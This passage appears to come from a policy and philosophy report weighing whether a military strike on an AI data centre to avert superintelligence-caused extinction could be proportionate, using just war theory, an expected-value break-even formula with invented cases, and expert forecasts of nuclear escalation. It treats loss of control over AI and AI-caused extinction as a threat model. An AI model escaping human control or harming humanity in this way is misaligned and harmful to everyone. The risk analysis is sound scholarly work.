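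The obvious reply is that other things are not equal when one of the errors ends in extinction. Fabre's rule favours restraint when the harms are similar in size, but it sets no threshold for how much larger the harm on one side must be before restraint becomes wrong. McMahan also accepts that a large enough benefit can justify harming the innocent. He would even permit killing five innocent people as a means of saving 10,000.

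A less obvious reply is that extinction risk threatens everyone, so a strike that lowers it benefits the same people it exposes to nuclear war. In McMahan's bombing example, by contrast, ten people die so that twenty different people may live. McMahan accepts that a benefit can offset a harm of the same kind to the same person, though his example is an economic one, in which a warehouse owner loses stock in a war that has also increased his sales. By extension, a woman in Brazil whose risk of dying in a nuclear war rises by 1 percentage point, while her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe falls by 5, has less to complain of than a bystander whom the bombers kill to save strangers. In her case, it seems fair to weigh the two risks more equally.

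That argument is probably the best answer to the twenty-to-one ratio, but it depends on her risk actually falling. If she thinks the AI danger is negligible, the coalition is risking her life based on its own opinion. The argument also leaves out the people at the target sites, who are certain to die if the strike goes as planned.

The ratio may be too high for another reason. McMahan describes a second attack, which saves twenty civilians and kills ten enemy soldiers who also serve as medics. Ten civilians whom the medics would have treated the next day die as a result. He thinks this attack is proportionate, because preventing a rescue is less serious than killing. Provoking a nuclear launch seems to fall between killing and preventing a rescue, since the coalition gives the missile's owner a reason to fire it but does not fire it itself. A ratio lower than twenty to one might therefore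 be right for deaths from retaliation. A supporter who lowers the ratio for this reason should not also discount the same deaths because an enemy chose them, since both adjustments rest on the same fact.

### Extinction and people who will never exist

So far, this report has treated extinction as 8 billion deaths. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if it involved mass suffering and early death. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that nothing else about extinction is bad, while further-loss views hold that humanity's absence is also bad.

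The best-known argument for a further loss comes from Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys humanity's entire future. Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years at a stable population. Counting each of them as a loss would make extinction 62,500 times as bad as the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive.

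Torres holds an equivalence view, on which humanity's absence harms nobody because nobody is left to suffer from it. If everyone freely chose not to have children, nobody would die early, and an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in the result. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, however, called such a choice "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Many people will find Sidgwick's verdict absurd and Parfit's comparison persuasive, although both rest on the same loss of future people.

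Just war theory lets us accept Parfit's comparison without counting 500 trillion future people when we judge whether a war is proportionate. The loss of the future may be very bad without being the kind of loss that can justify killing. Hurka favours the view that wars ultimately protect the rights of individuals, and people who will never exist have no rights to violate. He does count effects on later generations, such as the self-government of a nation's citizens a century from now, but those citizens will exist. He also denies that harms to many people always add up to a reason to kill, since not even a million people may kill someone to avoid being tickled. McMahan suggests that preventing a harm weighs more against the deaths of bystanders than giving someone a pure benefit does. Creating a happy person is at most a pure benefit, because it doesn't prevent any harm to her.

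These points count strongly against treating each possible person as equal to someone who would die in a nuclear war. They don't show that extinction adds nothing. Even on an equivalence view, people who knew that humanity was ending might suffer a despair that no other disaster would cause, and Torres counts that suffering. A theorist could also give the survival of humanity some weight of its own without multiplying it by the number of future births. (Large numbers bring a further problem, because they let minute probabilities decide the matter.)

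Those who do count future people must count them on both sides. *Extinction risks and resilience*, an article that takes nuclear war as its main example, concludes that such a war would be unlikely to end the human species. But on Sagan's figure, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction represents an expected loss of 5 trillion future people, far more than the war's 2 billion immediate victims. Someone who holds a further-loss view should therefore care less about how many people a nuclear war would kill than about whether humanity would recover from it.

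It also matters what kind of AI replaces us. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include that AI. Someone who uses this definition and thinks the AI's existence would be valuable might regard killing all human beings as a monstrous crime but see little or no loss beyond the deaths themselves. A few pro-extinctionists even think the absence of humanity would be an improvement. Most of them still condemn killing people to bring it about, so they too could count preventing the 8 billion deaths in favour of a strike.

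### A strike on a harmless project

Suppose the coalition has good evidence that a project is about to produce a lethal superintelligence. The coalition destroys the data centre, killing the thirty guards and technicians, and the other state does not retaliate. Captured records later show that the system could never have worked. Was the strike proportionate?

Objective proportionality depends on what a use of force actually does. By that standard the strike was disproportionate, because it killed thirty people and saved nobody. Evidence-relative proportionality, which Hurka calls "subjective", depends on what the evidence supported at the time, and the strike may have been proportionate in this sense. Belief-relative proportionality depends on what the leaders believed. It would excuse even a government that had convinced itself of the danger without good evidence, so it is a poor test of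 whether the leaders should have acted, though it may help in deciding how much to blame them.

The objective standard treats escalation risk oddly. If a strike carries a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war and the war does not come, only the thirty deaths count against it. A government that risked hundreds of millions of lives would be judged no worse than one that took no risk. The standard is also hard to apply to the harm a strike prevents because, as Hurka points out, even an objective judgement has to estimate what would have happened without the strike. Bombing a data centre destroys much of the evidence about what it would have produced. A government has to decide before it knows the outcome, so evidence-relative proportionality is the only standard it can use.

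If the project turned out to be harmless, the victims would have a complaint even if the coalition had reasoned impeccably. Rodin, in *Justifying Harm*, contrasts a villain whom a defender rightly harms with a bystander whom a rescuer bruises during a justified rescue. The villain has no complaint, but the bystander is owed an apology or compensation because the rescuer infringed his rights. The staff of a harmless project threatened nobody, so there is no basis for holding them liable. They were in the bystander's position, and the coalition would owe their families something. By Fabre's stricter standard, the strike was never justified, because an action is justified only if the facts warrant it and the agent has evidence that they do.

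Evidence-relative proportionality also needs a rule for handling probabilities. Patrick Tomlin's *Subjective Proportionality* (2019) argues against the natural rule, which is to replace the harms on each side with expected harms. To see why one might doubt that rule, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a stranger is about to release a virus that would kill 5 million people. Killing him would prevent five expected deaths and cause one, but he is almost certainly harmless, and few people would say that he has forfeited his life. Yet the expected harm is the same as if he were certainly about to murder five people.

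In *Risky Killing*, Seth Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is a graver wrong the more likely the killer thought it that the victim was innocent, because taking the greater risk shows less respect for the victim. A coalition that put the chance of danger at 10 per cent would be killing technicians whom it thought 90 per cent likely to be harmless. If the project proved harmless, killing them would be a worse wrong than if the coalition had been 95 per cent confident of the danger. Lazar extends the argument to the chance of killing anyone at all, which matters for the nuclear risk. The coalition knows that the residents of a city are innocent but not whether they will die, and the higher the escalation risk it knowingly accepts, the more seriously it wrongs them if they are killed.

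### War and other threats to everyone

Just war theorists have written little about force against dangers to the whole of humanity. The closest comparison is geoengineering. Milgrim (2026), in *Geoengineering as Defensive War*, argues that climate change is either an unjust war or so similar to one that just war theory should govern responses to it. States that face destruction would then have a right to defend themselves, perhaps by spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put sulphates into the atmosphere, and temperatures fell by about half a degree over the following year. Spraying is relatively cheap and could cool the planet within years, so a small group of states might try it without anyone else's agreement.

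But the defence would affect everyone. Some scientists suspect that the Pinatubo eruption contributed to flooding along the Mississippi and drought in the Sahel, and nobody can test the regional effects of deliberate spraying without doing it. A state that suffered a drought might claim self-defence against the state that had sprayed. Milgrim thinks just war theory, which developed for conflicts between identifiable enemies, would need revision to settle such competing claims or set the limits of proportionality.

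Similarly, in a strike on a data centre, a few states would endanger the whole world to protect themselves, and perhaps everyone else, from another danger. But the case for the strike is weaker in two ways. First, the harms of climate change are already visible and their human cause is not in serious doubt, while the extinction that the coalition fears is a contested prediction. Second, the states in Milgrim's argument have done little to cause climate change, while the coalition in MIRI's draft treaty would be led by the United States and China, whose companies have done the most to advance AI. The two countries still have a right to protect their people, but their role makes it harder to justify imposing the risks of a strike on countries that had no part in the race.

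Kucherenko (2023), in *Existential Threat as a Casus Belli*, argues that leaders invoke an "existential threat" to create urgency, so that people act first and leave their doubts for later. He also disputes the idea that states die. They are political projects, he says, and can return after conquest, as Poland did twice. Thirty of the fifty states on one scholar's list of dead states exist again today. He concludes that a threat to a state's existence is never a valid reason for war, and that governments should instead examine what each group in the population stands to gain or lose.

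Kucherenko's central argument does not apply to AI extinction. Poland could be restored because Poles survived, but nobody would be left to restore humanity. Kucherenko also contrasts the revival of states with the irreversible death of individual people. His warning about urgency is still relevant. He cites George W. Bush's 2003 claim that Iraq was a danger to the world, which helped to justify an invasion before anyone had established how the danger would arise. A government that says it must bomb a data centre to save humanity makes a larger claim, which its public would be even less able to check.

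The state under attack could also claim that its existence is at stake. Kucherenko notes that Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed nuclear use when "the very existence of the state is endangered", and that the American review of 2022 referred more loosely to vital interests. Losing one data centre would hardly endanger a state's existence, but a government that expected AI to determine which countries remained powerful might describe the loss of its data centres in those terms. The coalition would have to include that possibility in its estimate of escalation risk.

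## The expected-value comparison, worked through

A government that has estimated the escalation risk of a strike still needs to know how much risk would be too much. The simplest way to find out is by expected value, the method behind the earlier comparisons of expected deaths. Counted in lives, a strike on a data centre does more expected good than harm if

*a* × *s* × (1 − *b*) × *E* > *q* × *N* + *D*

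The left side is the expected number of lives the strike saves. *E* is the number of lives that would be lost in extinction, and the strike saves them only if the project would otherwise have caused extinction (probability *a*), the strike stops it for good (probability *s*), and no other project causes extinction in its place (probability 1 − *b*, where *b* is the chance that one does). The right side is the expected number of lives lost because of the strike. *N* is the number of lives that would be lost in a nuclear war, *q* is the escalation risk, and *D* is the strike's direct harm, such as the deaths of guards and technicians.

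*q* should include only the war risk that a strike adds. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that an AI race could itself make war more likely, because states might hand launch decisions to machines or fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. The government could therefore subtract from *q* the war risk that a strike removed by ending such a race, but it would have to add to *q* if the strike intensified the race.

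Setting the two sides equal and solving for *q* gives the break-even escalation risk, which is the expected lives saved minus *D*, all divided by *N*. Thirty deaths at the data centre lower it by less than a millionth of a percentage point. A conventional war that was certain to follow and killed 10 million people would lower it by 0.2 percentage points, which matters if the break-even risk is already below 1 per cent.

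### Four illustrative cases

The figures in these cases are invented. *E* is 8 billion lives. *N* is 5 billion, for a war between states with large arsenals and the famine that follows. This war is deadlier than the one in the earlier examples. *D* is small enough to ignore.

On a moderate estimate, the project has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, the strike has a 20 per cent chance of stopping it for good, and there is a 50 per cent chance that another project causes extinction anyway. Together, these figures mean the strike lowers extinction risk by half a percentage point and saves 40 million expected lives. Since a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, the break-even risk of escalation is 0.8 per cent, or one in 125.

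The second case raises the danger from this project to 90 per cent and keeps the other estimates the same. The third sets both that danger and the chance that another project causes extinction anyway at 90 per cent. The fourth returns to the moderate estimate but values humanity's future at a trillion lives.

| Case | Fall in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Break-even escalation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
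| 1. Moderate estimate | 0.5 points | 40 million | 0.8% |
| 2. This project is 90% likely to be fatal | 9 points | 720 million | 14.4% |
| 3. As case 2, and a replacement is 90% likely to be fatal | 1.8 points | 144 million | 2.9% |
| 4. Moderate estimate, future worth a trillion lives | 0.5 points | 5 billion | 100%, or 33% if nuclear war has a 1% chance of ending humanity |

A less deadly war raises all the figures that count only people now alive. If the war killed 2 billion people, the moderate estimate would allow an escalation risk of 2 per cent.

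### Why pessimism about AI does not settle the matter

The data centre is equally dangerous in cases 2 and 3, but the acceptable risk of nuclear war differs by a factor of five because it depends on how much the strike lowers extinction risk. A very high extinction risk may be hard to lower.

Someone who puts the danger at 90 per cent will find case 2 hard to defend. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting disaster concern the way all modern AI is made, so they apply equally to the next laboratory's AI. A pessimist who thinks this project is almost certainly fatal, but gives the world an even chance of surviving later ones, needs to explain what will have changed.

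A person with a lower estimate of AI extinction risk may have more reason to strike. Suppose an official believes that AI is usually manageable but that one reckless laboratory has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone. She puts the chance of a later catastrophe at 10 per cent because she thinks other laboratories are more careful. If a strike has the same 20 per cent chance of success, her break-even escalation risk is 8.6 per cent, three times that of the thorough pessimist.

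If another project is certain to cause extinction anyway, bombing one AI project saves nobody, and no escalation risk is acceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model with a related result about AI developers. It first gives a break-even condition for a nuclear first strike, in which the prize must exceed the destruction that follows failure multiplied by the odds against success (plus a fixed cost). Leaving the fixed cost aside, the prize must exceed the destruction if the chance of success is even, and must exceed nine times the destruction if the chance is one in ten. A worse war therefore makes a first strike harder to justify. In the race to build human-level AI, however, a player who waits does not lower the chance of catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe gives that player no reason to wait. Bombing one developer would be pointless for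 the same reason, because the chance of catastrophe would stay the same.

The pessimist in case 3 can reply that most victims of a nuclear war would have died soon anyway, because even after the strike there is an 88 per cent chance that this project or a replacement kills everyone. If we count only the victims who would otherwise have survived, the war's death toll falls from 5 billion to 590 million, and the break-even risk rises from 2.9 to 24 per cent.

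The arithmetic is right, but it would be a bad rule for governments. The more firmly a government believes other people are doomed, the less the rule counts their lives, even if those people think the belief is false. The rule also ignores the years they would have had before the AI arrived. Murder is no less serious when the victim was already ill, and the four cases follow the same principle by counting every death in full.

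### One strike and a lasting regime

Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide ban, and the expected-value calculation for a ban that works is very different from the one for a single strike. A strike removes one project and leaves its competitors free to continue, while a ban that stops every project also removes the danger from replacements. The result for a ban therefore depends on whether it lasts as long as it is needed.

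Suppose the regime has a 50 per cent chance of holding. For someone who thinks superintelligence is 90 per cent likely to be fatal, the regime saves 3.6 billion expected lives, and the break-even escalation risk is 72 per cent. The same person should accept an escalation risk of no more than 2.9 per cent for the isolated strike in case 3. For someone who puts the overall danger at 5 per cent, the regime's break-even risk is 4 per cent.

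Those larger figures have to cover every strike, threat and crisis over the regime's life. If the person with the 5 per cent estimate expected ten strikes on nuclear-armed states, each could carry an escalation risk of only about 0.4 per cent, half of what the moderate estimate allows for a strike on its own. The regime would be much easier to justify if no strikes were necessary. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that this is possible, because once political leaders understand how dangerous an arms race would be for everyone, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough", provided that states behave rationally.

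When a government defies the ban, a strike deserves credit only for the difference it makes to the regime's survival, not for everything the regime achieves. Suppose that ignoring one violation would cut the regime's chance of holding from 50 to 40 per cent, because other states would conclude that the ban was a bluff. For the pessimist, preventing that 10-point drop would save 720 million lives in expectation, which brings the break-even figure back to the 14.4 per cent of case 2. A strike that drove a nuclear power out of the regime would instead make the regime less likely to hold, so it could raise the risk of AI extinction as well as the risk of nuclear war.

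Even a 50 per cent chance may be too high. Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last for decades, and that five years would reduce the danger but might not be enough. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months, and that one by the United States and China without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They also cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a project would need less than half a per cent of the original computation, which a much smaller data centre could provide. Their treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips.

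In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers whether the United States and China might restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and concludes that a stable arrangement would depend on verification. A state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has a reason to cheat first. Better inspections could therefore reduce the risk of AI extinction more than better missiles would, without raising the risk of nuclear war.

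### What a delay is worth

A government whose data centre has been destroyed may build another. Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that threats and sabotage will slow AI, counting a delay of six months as success. Under the formula, such a delay would not count, because a strike succeeds only if it stops the project for good.

If the project resumes a year later and is just as dangerous, the strike has given everyone at most one more year of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts average remaining life expectancy at about 40 years, so a year is worth one fortieth of a life. If the danger is 5 per cent, even a strike certain to cause the delay would justify an escalation risk of at most 0.2 per cent. If researchers used the year to halve the danger, that limit would rise to 4 per cent.

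Delaney makes the same point in words. He compares possible futures by weighing the value of a negotiated slowdown against how bad a nuclear war would be. The slowdown's value depends on the chance of solving alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) in the time gained.

No one knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and making its AI more capable. In one scenario, based on a forecasting group's judgements, the laboratory has a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control of its AI if it develops at full speed. If it first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, the chance falls to 8 per cent, even when the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work.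 At the scenario's most likely level of research productivity, every 2.9 months of full-time safety work halves the danger.

If losing control meant extinction, cutting its probability from 75 to 8 per cent would save 5.4 billion expected lives, more than enough to outweigh a nuclear war that was certain to happen. But a strike could hardly produce that cut, because in Gan's model it comes from a laboratory using its own chips for safety research, and the strike destroys those chips. A government that has just been bombed is also likely to rebuild in a hurry and in secret. Researchers elsewhere could use the delay to study safety, but this would help only if the bombed laboratory later adopted what they had learned.

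The formula also omits the good that the project might have done. This omission favours the strike, because Hurka counts the loss of valuable research against a war. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. That is 62 million a year. If the AI in case 1 would have prevented all those deaths, a strike with a 20 per cent chance of stopping it would cause about 12 million expected deaths for each year without the AI's benefits. After little more than three years, these deaths would offset the 40 million lives the strike saves.

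His simplest model is even less favourable to a strike. It assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the aim is to maximise expected years of life, building one immediately is then better than never building one, unless the chance of extinction exceeds 97 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute that the choice is between now and never, since a ban could end once the danger had passed. Bostrom finds that a delay, usually of less than ten years, is often better when the initial danger is high and safety is improving. He also considers only people who already exist, and notes that very long delays can be best if future generations count. His model still reveals a weakness in the case for striking. Extinction by a superintelligence is speculative, as are the cures it might bring, and a government that counts the harm should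 also count the benefit.

### Future people on both sides

Case 4 differs from case 1 only in the value of the future, yet the break-even escalation risk rises from 0.8 to 100 per cent. If the future is worth a trillion lives, cutting extinction risk by half a percentage point saves an expected 5 billion lives, as many as the war would kill. Someone who valued the future at 10 trillion lives would accept the certainty of nuclear war in exchange for cutting extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points.

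The result depends on the assumption that humanity is sure to recover from a nuclear war. If the war has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, the expected loss grows by 10 billion lives on top of the 5 billion immediate deaths, and the break-even figure falls to 33 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance, it falls to 9 per cent.

Using Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people, and assuming a nuclear war would have a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, the strike breaks even if its risk of causing that war is almost exactly 50 per cent. This is because the strike lowers the risk of extinction from AI by half a percentage point, while the war would create a separate extinction risk of 1 percentage point.

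Someone who reasons this way needs a reliable estimate of the chance that nuclear war would end humanity, and that chance may change. A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* agrees that the arsenals of the time were very unlikely to cause extinction directly, but warns that a new arms race could make extinction much more likely. States then had about 14,000 nuclear weapons, down from more than 70,000 at the height of the Cold War.

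### The sum as a test of proportionality

This arithmetic is mainly worth doing because it forces people to state their assumptions. Two officials who disagree about a strike can use the formula to find out whether they differ about the danger of the project, the chance of destroying it, or what other laboratories will do next.

The comparison also applies one standard to both risks. An official who dismisses a half-point fall in extinction risk as too speculative must give a reason for treating a half-point rise in the risk of nuclear war as decisive. A supporter of the strike who takes every small chance of extinction seriously also needs a reason to dismiss the chance of retaliation.

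The break-even figure is very imprecise. If the project's danger, the strike's chance of success and the chance that no replacement causes extinction could each be half or double the moderate estimate, the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 6.4 per cent. Even a range this wide may be enough to rule out a strike. If advisers put the chance of nuclear retaliation at one in five, the strike fails the expected-value comparison in all three cases that count only people now alive.

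On the moderate estimate, a bombing campaign certain to kill 39 million people, with no risk of nuclear war, would pass the expected-value test because it would save 40 million expected lives, but hardly anyone would call it proportionate. One commenter on a forum copy of Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, objected to this kind of reasoning, where a quick expected-value calculation seems to justify something extreme.

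The expected-value sum ignores who dies and who kills them. A death counts the same whether the victim is an engineer on the project, a voter in the coalition or a farmer in a neutral country, and whether the coalition caused it or failed to prevent it. A government could add moral weights, but it would have to take them from a moral theory. McMahan's illustrative ratio of twenty to one, for example, would cut the moderate break-even figure from 0.8 to 0.04 per cent. Most such weights make a strike harder to justify, although giving less weight to deaths from retaliation, because the enemy chooses to retaliate, would make it easier. A strike that fails the unweighted sum is therefore unlikely to be proportionate, but passing is not enough, because the strike must still be justified to the people it endangers.

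## What is known about the two risks

The United States destroyed two cities with nuclear bombs in 1945, states have since tested about 2,000 more, and engineers can calculate what one would do to a given city. Nobody has yet seen an AI capable of killing everyone. People who compare the two dangers often describe nuclear war as the known one and AI extinction as the speculative one. That is right about the weapons' effects, but a government deciding whether to bomb a data centre also needs to know how likely the other side is to respond with a nuclear weapon, and it has little more than expert opinion to go on.

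### Forecasts of nuclear war

Williams, Karger and colleagues conducted the largest survey of expert opinion on the subject, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of reasoning. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent in a sample of the American public.

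Earlier panels answered different questions, so the best way to compare them is to convert each forecast into a yearly rate.

| Panel | Event | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 nuclear experts, 2022 | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
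| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | 10 million killed before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 10 million killed before 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

The highest rate is more than forty times the lowest. Some of that gap exists because the questions differed, since one bomb on a town would count as an attack but would not kill a tenth of humanity. Even on the same question, though, experts gave two to five times the superforecasters' rate. There is little evidence so far of who is right. No nuclear attack occurred in the ten years after 2005, but that year's panel had put the chance of one at only about 20 per cent. Expertise may not help much either, since 23 people with no specialist training gave a median of 30 per cent in 1997, almost the same as the experts.

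A yearly rate also covers every route to nuclear war, whereas proportionality depends on the risk that a strike would add. Williams and colleagues came closer to measuring that added risk by asking participants how particular events would change their forecasts. The median participant expected open fighting between Russia and NATO to make 10 million nuclear deaths three times as likely. Tripling the risk adds 10 percentage points for someone who starts from 5 per cent and 2 points for someone who starts from 1 per cent.

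Those are probably the most useful figures available, but they come from a different case. One night of missile strikes on a data centre might lead to something less serious than a war between Russia and NATO, or it might start a war of that kind. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia or Eastern Europe, so the survey is weak evidence of how officials in Beijing or Moscow would react to an attack.

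### Estimates made during a crisis

Leaders and intelligence agencies have sometimes estimated the risk of nuclear war during a crisis. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) reports that John F. Kennedy guessed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. In 2022, American intelligence agencies put the chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine at 50 per cent if his army faced a particular defeat. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that this defeat was the encirclement of Russian troops in Kherson, while Bunn describes it as a threat to Crimea. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson before Ukraine could trap its forces, so the encirclement never happened and nobody knows whether the estimate was accurate.

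Independent forecasters disagreed widely that autumn, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects several of their predictions. In early October, Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, estimated a 16 per cent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Six weeks later, Good Judgment, another forecasting organisation, estimated 5 per cent. The physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of imminent global nuclear war at 17 per cent, while Samotsvety put the chance of a nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine at 1.6 per cent.

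Even rough estimates like these affect policy. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said in early 2025 that fear of nuclear use was one reason for withholding long-range weapons from Ukraine, "even if the possibility went from 5 to 15 per cent". The 10-percentage-point increase in his example is more than twelve times the break-even figure in the earlier moderate case.

Vague wording adds to the problem. Williams and colleagues cite a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent. Yudkowsky's "some risk" of nuclear exchange is no more precise, so two governments could both accept that wording while having very different probabilities in mind.

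### Thirty-six experts and twenty-five deaths

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) is the most direct attempt to measure escalation. It drew on three workshops with 36 nuclear experts, country specialists and forecasters. Each participant read four scenarios set in 2029, in which a crisis between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China had already killed twenty-five people, close to the thirty killed in the strike imagined earlier. Participants then estimated the chance that the crisis would reach each of five stages: a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and finally a nuclear attack on an American state.

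The answers differed by many orders of magnitude. In one scenario involving China, one participant's figures implied about a one-in-eleven chance of all-out nuclear war, while another's implied roughly one in a billion trillion. The variation was so great that the researchers could not tell whether North Korea, Russia or China was the most dangerous opponent. Nuclear specialists and professional forecasters did not differ in any consistent way.

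Part of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10 per cent chance gets one in 100,000 for all five, while someone who gives each step 1 per cent gets one in 10 billion. The researchers did not require participants to estimate shortcuts, such as a jump from the first deaths straight to nuclear use. They concede that this may have biased the results towards step-by-step escalation, in which case some of the smallest totals are too low. They still attribute most of the disagreement to the subject rather than the method. Participants tended to be confident about how a crisis would unfold, but between them they named five to eight different routes to all-out war as the most likely in each scenario.

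An earlier exercise, which used no ladder, had a similar result. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear strike on London. Their estimates ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion.

Workshop participants generally expected the first nuclear explosion to be a test or a demonstration, perhaps over the sea, and about two-thirds of their estimates implied that the two sides had a reasonable prospect of stopping there. In assessing proportionality, a government that counts any nuclear explosion as escalation should therefore not multiply the whole probability of escalation by the death toll of a full war. It also needs the probability that first use would lead to general war, and the participants disagreed about that too.

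### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

States have attacked nuclear-armed states in a few cases. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River and killed about thirty border guards. Soviet officials hinted throughout the summer at a nuclear strike on China, which had tested its first bomb five years earlier, but the two governments opened talks that autumn. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers seized mountain positions near Kargil on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India drove them out but kept its aircraft from crossing the line.

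In the two recent cases, the attacks reached deeper into the target state's territory. Ukraine has hit refineries, depots and airfields far inside Russia, and in June 2025 its drones destroyed bombers from Russia's nuclear forces. Russia had loosened its nuclear doctrine the previous November but answered with conventional weapons. In May 2025, India struck targets in Pakistan after a massacre of tourists in Kashmir. Four days of fighting followed, which Bunn describes as the first large-scale air combat, missile strikes and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states.

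None of these four attacks led to nuclear use, which is good evidence against the view that any attack on a nuclear power must end in nuclear war, but weak evidence about how likely escalation is. If each attack had carried a one-in-five chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) that all four would end without it. An escalation risk of even 5 per cent would defeat most versions of the case for a strike, and a record of twenty attacks without nuclear use could not rule it out, because at that level of risk all twenty would end without nuclear use more than a third of the time.

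The cases are also not a random sample, because attackers choose targets and methods that they expect the other side to tolerate, as India did when it kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. An open attack by a coalition of great powers on a country's most valuable technology would be a different sort of provocation. But it would seize no land and threaten no nuclear forces, and the coalition could say so beforehand. Participants in the Carnegie Endowment workshop on China thought that threats to the regime were especially likely to cause escalation. The loss of a whole AI industry might count as such a threat, even if the loss of a single data centre did not.

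On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud facilities. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attacks interrupted banking and payments. They happened during an existing war, and neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so we can learn almost nothing from them about the chance that a strike on a data centre would start a nuclear war. No state has yet made the kind of attack that Yudkowsky proposed.

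### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The number of deaths to expect in a nuclear war is less certain than it first seems. Weapons designers can predict blast, heat and radiation fairly well, and those effects alone could kill hundreds of millions of people in a war between the countries with the largest arsenals. The estimates in the billions depend on famine. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight, cooling the climate and ruining harvests for years.

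Lili Xia and colleagues modelled this process in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than 2 billion. The earlier examples use deaths on the same scale. In the smallest war they modelled, with about 100 weapons, roughly 255 million people would die of hunger. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, which is plausible in such a crisis but makes a great difference to importers.

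Each result depends on a chain of estimates: how much of a city burns, how much of the smoke is soot, how high it rises, how far temperatures fall, and how farmers and governments respond. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated that a war with 100 small weapons would send far less soot into the upper atmosphere. Its critics replied that it had modelled an area with too little to burn. The US National Academies reviewed the field in 2025 and found important gaps in data and models throughout the chain. They recommended that independent teams run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists do. The estimated death toll is therefore based on real physics, but it could differ by a factor of twenty depending on the size of the war and how much soot it produces.

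There is much less evidence about the chance that a nuclear war would end humanity. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, nuclear specialists gave a median estimate of 0.55 per cent for the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.074 per cent. Dividing those figures by the same groups' estimates for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity suggests that about 7 per cent of such wars would end in extinction according to the specialists, and about 2 per cent according to the superforecasters, though dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what any individual believed. These percentages are close to the 5 and 1 per cent used earlier, and anyone who gives great weight to future generations has to choose between the higher and lower figures with almost no evidence.

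### Estimates of AI extinction

In October 2026 a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* published its assessment of the century's threats to health. It reported that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, while AI specialists put it at 3 per cent. Anderson (2026) explains in *Is The World Ending?* that both figures come from the same 2022 tournament, which ended before the release of ChatGPT. A government that cited the report as the latest expert opinion would therefore be relying on judgements made before anyone had used the AI systems now in question.

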